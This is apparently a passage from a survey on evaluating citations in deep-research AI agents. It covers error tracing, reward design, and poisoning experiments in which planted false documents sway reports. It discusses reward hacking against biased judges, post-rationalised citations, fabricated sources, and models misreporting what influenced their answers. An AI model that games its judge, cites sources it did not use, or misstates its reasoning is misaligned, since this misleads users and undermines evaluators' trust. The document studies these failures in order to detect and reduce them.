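| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who only opens the links will usually find a page on the right topic but miss most of the problems. The last column may be somewhat too low, though, because the parser applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the link wasn't meant to support. The sample is also probably smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions, since success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30.

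The same paper varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The reported drop of "approximately 42%" is the average of the two falls of 62 and 22 percentage points, so it describes neither model well. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too much material. The parser's rule could also contribute to the drop in support if longer research leads to longer passages with a single link at the end.

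These percentages cover only sentences with a citation. *DREAM* (2026) tests three open systems on the 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level problems in 22 fields (*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, 2025). Two of the systems, Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research, scored only 4.78 and 1.03 for citations, mainly because they rarely linked a claim to a source. Smolagents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose citations passed the support check 54.2% of the time in the other audit. The two results are compatible because a system can leave most of its claims without a source and still cite fairly well when it does cite. Using a different judge model in *DREAM* changed the scores slightly but barely affected the ranking.

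*DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks must account for differences in settings, model versions and how the measures are defined, and the choice of judge also matters.

### Finding the agent that made an error

A low score for a whole report doesn't tell a developer what to repair. Hirsch and colleagues, whose four types of error separate hallucinations from citation mistakes, also trace each faulty sentence to the agent that introduced the fault. Suppose a research agent reads the Quay Street page and writes in its notes that the bridge is 150 metres long, with a link to the page. The orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report, copies the sentence and the link. The tracing method works backwards:

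1. It finds a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but lacks support from its cited pages.
2. It compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator received. If that material doesn't fully support the sentence, the orchestrator made the error, and the search ends.
3. If the material does support it, the method removes the passages that have no citation and tests support again. It then removes the passages whose citations the sentence leaves out and tests once more. A failure in either test is a citation mistake by the orchestrator.
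4. If the sentence passes every test, the method repeats them on the agent that wrote the supporting passage. It stops when an agent fails or when it reaches an original web page.

Here the orchestrator passes because its notes did give 150 metres, but the research agent fails because the page gives 120. GPT-5 mini makes the decisions at each step.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open systems, using 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They also sampled sentences from each agent to find out how often it made mistakes, whether or not those mistakes reached the final report. The results for Nvidia's AI-Q were:

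| Agent | Sampled output with an error | Share of final errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher, summarising several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Searcher, extracting from one page | 3.8% | none |

The researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but is blamed for far fewer errors, partly because the method stops at the first failing agent it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. So although the orchestrator is blamed for 84.7% of the errors, a perfect orchestrator wouldn't necessarily remove that many.

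The tracing also shows that different systems need different repairs. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In MS-Agent, nearly all of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes. Some citations pointed to another agent's notes instead of a web page, which may be fairly easy to correct. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on RACE, DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, so a quality score alone would not have revealed the problem.

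Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs to AI-Q, this time with 50 questions. In one, they replaced the researcher's notes with the more reliable extracts from single pages. In the other, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
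| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so a five-point gain is encouraging but uncertain. After the extra instruction, the orchestrator's share of the remaining errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%.

### Using labels as a training reward

A developer can also train a model to produce text that gets better labels. Leung and colleagues trace this idea back to work from 2022 by Menick and others, who trained a model with the yes-or-no verdicts of a second model that judged whether a quotation supported a claim. Current methods usually combine the verdicts with other goals. In DeepRubric, the training method by Zhu and colleagues, the model writes several reports on the same question, and each report receives a reward:

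*R* = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × use of search tools

Training makes the reports that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two reports differ only in citation quality, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their rewards differ by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A difference of 0.16 in the content score has the same effect.

The table shows scores at different stages of training. DR Tulu is an earlier model of the same size, trained with a similar mix of rewards. The citation scores come from a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, and the quality scores from DeepResearch Bench. Both use a scale from 0 to 100 and the benchmarks' official scoring methods.

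| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 | 38.0 |
| DeepRubric after 75 steps | 89.3 | 72.1 | 41.9 |
| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 | 41.8 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 43.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 | 46.9 |

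Citations clearly improved during DeepRubric's training, although almost all the gain in recall came in the first 75 steps. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward, because Zhu and colleagues varied how they wrote the content criteria but kept the citation reward in every comparison. DR Tulu's citation scores fell slightly between 1,000 and 1,900 steps while its reports got better, so the parts of a combined reward don't always rise together. Both small models cite more reliably than OpenAI's system, though its reports score higher on quality.

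#### How a judge's bias affects training

During training, the judge's mistakes become part of the goal. Leung and colleagues' error counts show roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose a citation earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not:

| Judge | Average reward for a supported citation | Average reward for an unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 | 0.02 |

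Both judges favour good citations by a wide margin, so random mistakes in their judgements would mostly slow training down. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous, because training will reinforce any kind of sentence that reliably gets an undeserved reward. The eight judges in Leung and colleagues' test rejected nearly all claims that reversed the truth, but only about 86% of claims with subtler faults, such as half-truths or credit given to the wrong person. Training could therefore push a model from obvious errors towards subtle ones.

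A strict judge could instead encourage a model to replace facts with transitions and generalities. Under Zhu and colleagues' scoring rule, a sentence that needs no source gets full marks, while a properly cited fact would score only 0.53 on average with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Leung and colleagues similarly expect training with strict judges to make models hedge too much or cite too little. They didn't train a model to test this, so these effects are predictions.

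Copying is another easy way to get a high reward. If the Quay Street chatbot repeated its page word for word and added a link, its citation score would be perfect, even if the user had asked who designed the bridge. Judges also tend to accept text that shares wording with the source, which would make copying even more likely to earn a high reward. A separate reward for content reduces the problem because a copied page often won't answer the question.

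Content rewards can also miss errors. Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports and compared the scores of the original and altered versions. The original failed to score higher in 46 cases with DeepRubric's criteria, which come from evidence collected before the question was written, and in 99 cases with criteria that a model wrote from the question and some search results.

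Leung and colleagues also cite experiments on rubric-based training in which weak judges produced gains that did not carry over to stronger judges. A rising reward shows only that the model is getting better at scoring well with one judge, so a developer should test the trained model with a judge not used in training and have people check a sample of claims.

### From a high score to factual accuracy

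A high attribution score shows that, as far as the judge can tell, the output agrees with the chosen references. It is weaker evidence that the output is accurate in general, because of four problems that each need a separate check: the references can be false, a supported answer can be wrong, the model may have ignored the source it cites, and the source may not exist.

#### False sources

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted misleading documents among the material that deep-research systems could find. For each of 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, they chose a false conclusion and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents that supported it. They kept 5,933 documents that five models with web search had identified as misleading. They counted how many final reports endorsed the false conclusion, not counting those that only mentioned or rejected it. DeepSeek-V4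 Pro also judged the reports, and it agreed with human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports.

The table gives averages for two open systems, each running on three different models.

| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No planted document | 0% |
| One planted document | 54.7% |
| Three planted documents | 61.0% |
| Five planted documents | 58.3% |
| Documents from low-authority institutions | 46.2% |
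| Documents written as social media posts | 37.5% |
| Documents introduced before the research began | 40.5% |
| Documents introduced just before the final report | 85.5% |

One document was usually enough to make a system adopt the false conclusion, and extra copies added little. Timing mattered much more, probably because a system that retrieves a false claim early may still find evidence against it. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which could also search the live web, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of cases with one document and 54% with three.

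These rates apply when a misleading document is already in the system's material, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Attribution scoring can't detect the problem, because a claim that repeats a planted document and links to it is scored as attributable.

An additional check tests the source itself against independent evidence. Every planted document had failed such a test when the five models examined it directly, but the research systems didn't reliably apply one while they worked. Zhu, Li and colleagues tried two defences on one of the open systems, DeerFlow. Without either defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. A prompt that asked for corroboration reduced this to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and for one model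 this was worse than either defence alone.

The second agent searched the same material as the first, including the planted documents, so it could find the false claim again and treat it as confirmation. A better check would exclude the source of the claim and look for evidence with a different origin. It should also happen before the system writes its conclusions, since exposure to the planted documents did the most damage when it came late.

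#### Supported claims and correct conclusions

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* tests whether a model that judges if a source supports a claim can also recognise a correct conclusion. The researchers ran the 3-billion-parameter AttrScore model on 843 examples from PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical studies. Its verdicts on support agreed with the correct answers at almost exactly the rate expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.02). The researchers treat this as the expected result for a model that judges support.

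The figure would probably be higher with a better judge. A study's abstract contains evidence about its conclusion, so a strong model that read the abstract carefully should do better than chance. But the result rules out using this judge's support score as a measure of medical accuracy.

Asai and colleagues found a similar pattern on SciFact, where the task is to decide whether a scientific claim is true. GPT-4o without search was right 77.8% of the time and had a citation F1 of 0. Letting it search a collection of papers raised its citation F1 to 47.9, which made its answers much easier to verify, but raised its accuracy only to 79.3%.

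Measuring correctness requires answers or key points that experts have prepared independently of the model's citations. ScholarQABench, a benchmark by Asai and colleagues, includes these for some of its tasks and reports correctness and citation scores separately. Without them, a specialist has to check a sample of the model's conclusions against the wider evidence, including studies the model didn't cite.

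#### Whether the model used its source

A model can answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the claim and influenced it, whereas "faithful" usually means only that a claim agrees with the source.

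They tested Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, in four steps:

1. They asked a question and recorded the answer, such as "Carl Weathers" for the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
2. They added the cited words to the end of another document.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document among the sources.
4. They counted how often the model cited the altered document for the same words.

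In one case, the model cited the text of a 1974 speech by Richard Nixon after the researchers had added the actor's name to it. The model did the same with 12% of randomly chosen documents, 57% of documents that it had treated as relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% of documents that it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude the 30–37% of cases in which the original words didn't reappear in the new answer.

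The paper's abstract says "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which is too broad because the 57% refers to citations of specially altered documents, not the model's normal citations. Many of the altered documents also didn't support the claim, so a good judge of support could reject them. The experiment shows that Command R+ sometimes chooses citations by matching words, so some of its correct citations are probably afterthoughts too.

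Removing the source gives a more direct test. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end each reply by stating what information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as having influenced it if the model gave that answer at most once in the four repeats, and as having made no difference if it gave that answer at least three times. They excluded cases where it gave the answer twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether answers matched and whether the closing statement credited the user.

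A model's own account of what it used is poor evidence of what influenced its answer. When eleven frontier models reported whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers, their balanced accuracies were 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of them acknowledged influential suggestions in 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited the user in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

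Training can improve these accounts. Zhou and colleagues used the removal test to correct the closing statements in a model's own replies, then trained the model on the corrected versions. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86, though the trained model was still wrong in about one case in six. Training only on users' suggestions made the statements less accurate for other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages, so the training data need to cover every kind of source the system will use.

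A developer can apply the same removal test to the Quay Street chatbot by asking about the bridge four times without the council's page. If the chatbot still answers "2019" at least three times, its citation is correct but the answer didn't depend on the page. A reader can still use the citation to confirm the date, but if the council later corrects the page, a chatbot that answers from memory may keep giving the old date.

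#### Sources that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent the source itself. When GPT-4 had to cite recent research without searching, Asai and colleagues found that it fabricated 78–90% of its citations. Search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that models cited, using a program instead of a judge model:

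1. The program requests the page. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the address is broken. The researchers made an exception for servers that refused access, since these often block automated visitors.
2. For a broken address, the program searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and has since gone offline. If not, the model probably invented the address.

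Across ten systems, 5–18% of addresses were broken, and 3–13% had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented addresses as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented, which inflates the rates.

They also found a higher rate for deep-research agents (10.7%) than for models that search once and answer (4.8%), but the comparison includes only two agents. Google's had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. The difference therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

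Medicine was among the fields with the highest rates of broken links. On health care questions, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were broken, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links to real pages that had gone offline, but a patient or doctor can't use those to check a claim either.

This problem is the easiest of the four to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a link checker and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of confirmed broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checker couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls, slow servers and blocked access. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already rejected.

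A developer with access to the system's logs can also compare each cited address with the pages the system retrieved, as Hirsch and colleagues did. This catches invented addresses even when a website blocks the link checker. Claims whose only source doesn't exist should count as unattributed, because the judge has no text to compare them with. The evaluator should report them separately from claims that never had a link.
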